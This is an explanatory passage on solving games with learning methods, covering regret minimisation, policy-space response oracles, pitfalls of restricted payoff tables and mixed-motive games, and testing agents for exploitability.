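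Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker and similar games, tracks regret at each decision point and averages the strategies it produces during training. In two-player zero-sum games, this average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds of training, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. For games too large to store regrets in a table, researchers estimate them with a neural network, whose errors limit how close the strategy is guaranteed to get to equilibrium.

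Another approach restricts the game to a small set of strategies and adds to it gradually. Policy-space response oracles, a widely used version, work as follows:

1. Start with a few strategies for each player.
2. Simulate matches between them and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Find an equilibrium of the table.
4. Train a new strategy for each player to do as well as possible against that equilibrium.
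5. Add the new strategies and repeat until they bring no further gain.

An equilibrium of a payoff table that covers only some strategies need not be an equilibrium of the full game. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock and then add paper, the best reply to it. Both play paper in the equilibrium of the new table, but a player who stopped adding strategies there would lose every time to scissors. Estimating the payoffs by simulation adds further error, from chance and from differences between the simulator and the real setting.

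Solution methods have fewer guarantees in mixed-motive games than in zero-sum ones. Averaging strategies over training may not produce a Nash equilibrium, and the payoff table may have several equilibria, so the result depends on which one the designer's method selects. An agent's average training score can also be misleading, because it measures how well the agent does with its training partners, and other partners may follow different conventions. Developers can check for this problem by pairing agents from separate training runs.

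Developers can test whether an agent is exploitable by fixing its strategy and training a new agent against it. If the new agent earns much more than the equilibrium payoff, the strategy has a weakness. A strategy that passes this test may still have a weakness, because training can miss the best response. When the new agent sees only part of the state, finding the exact best response is PSPACE-complete.
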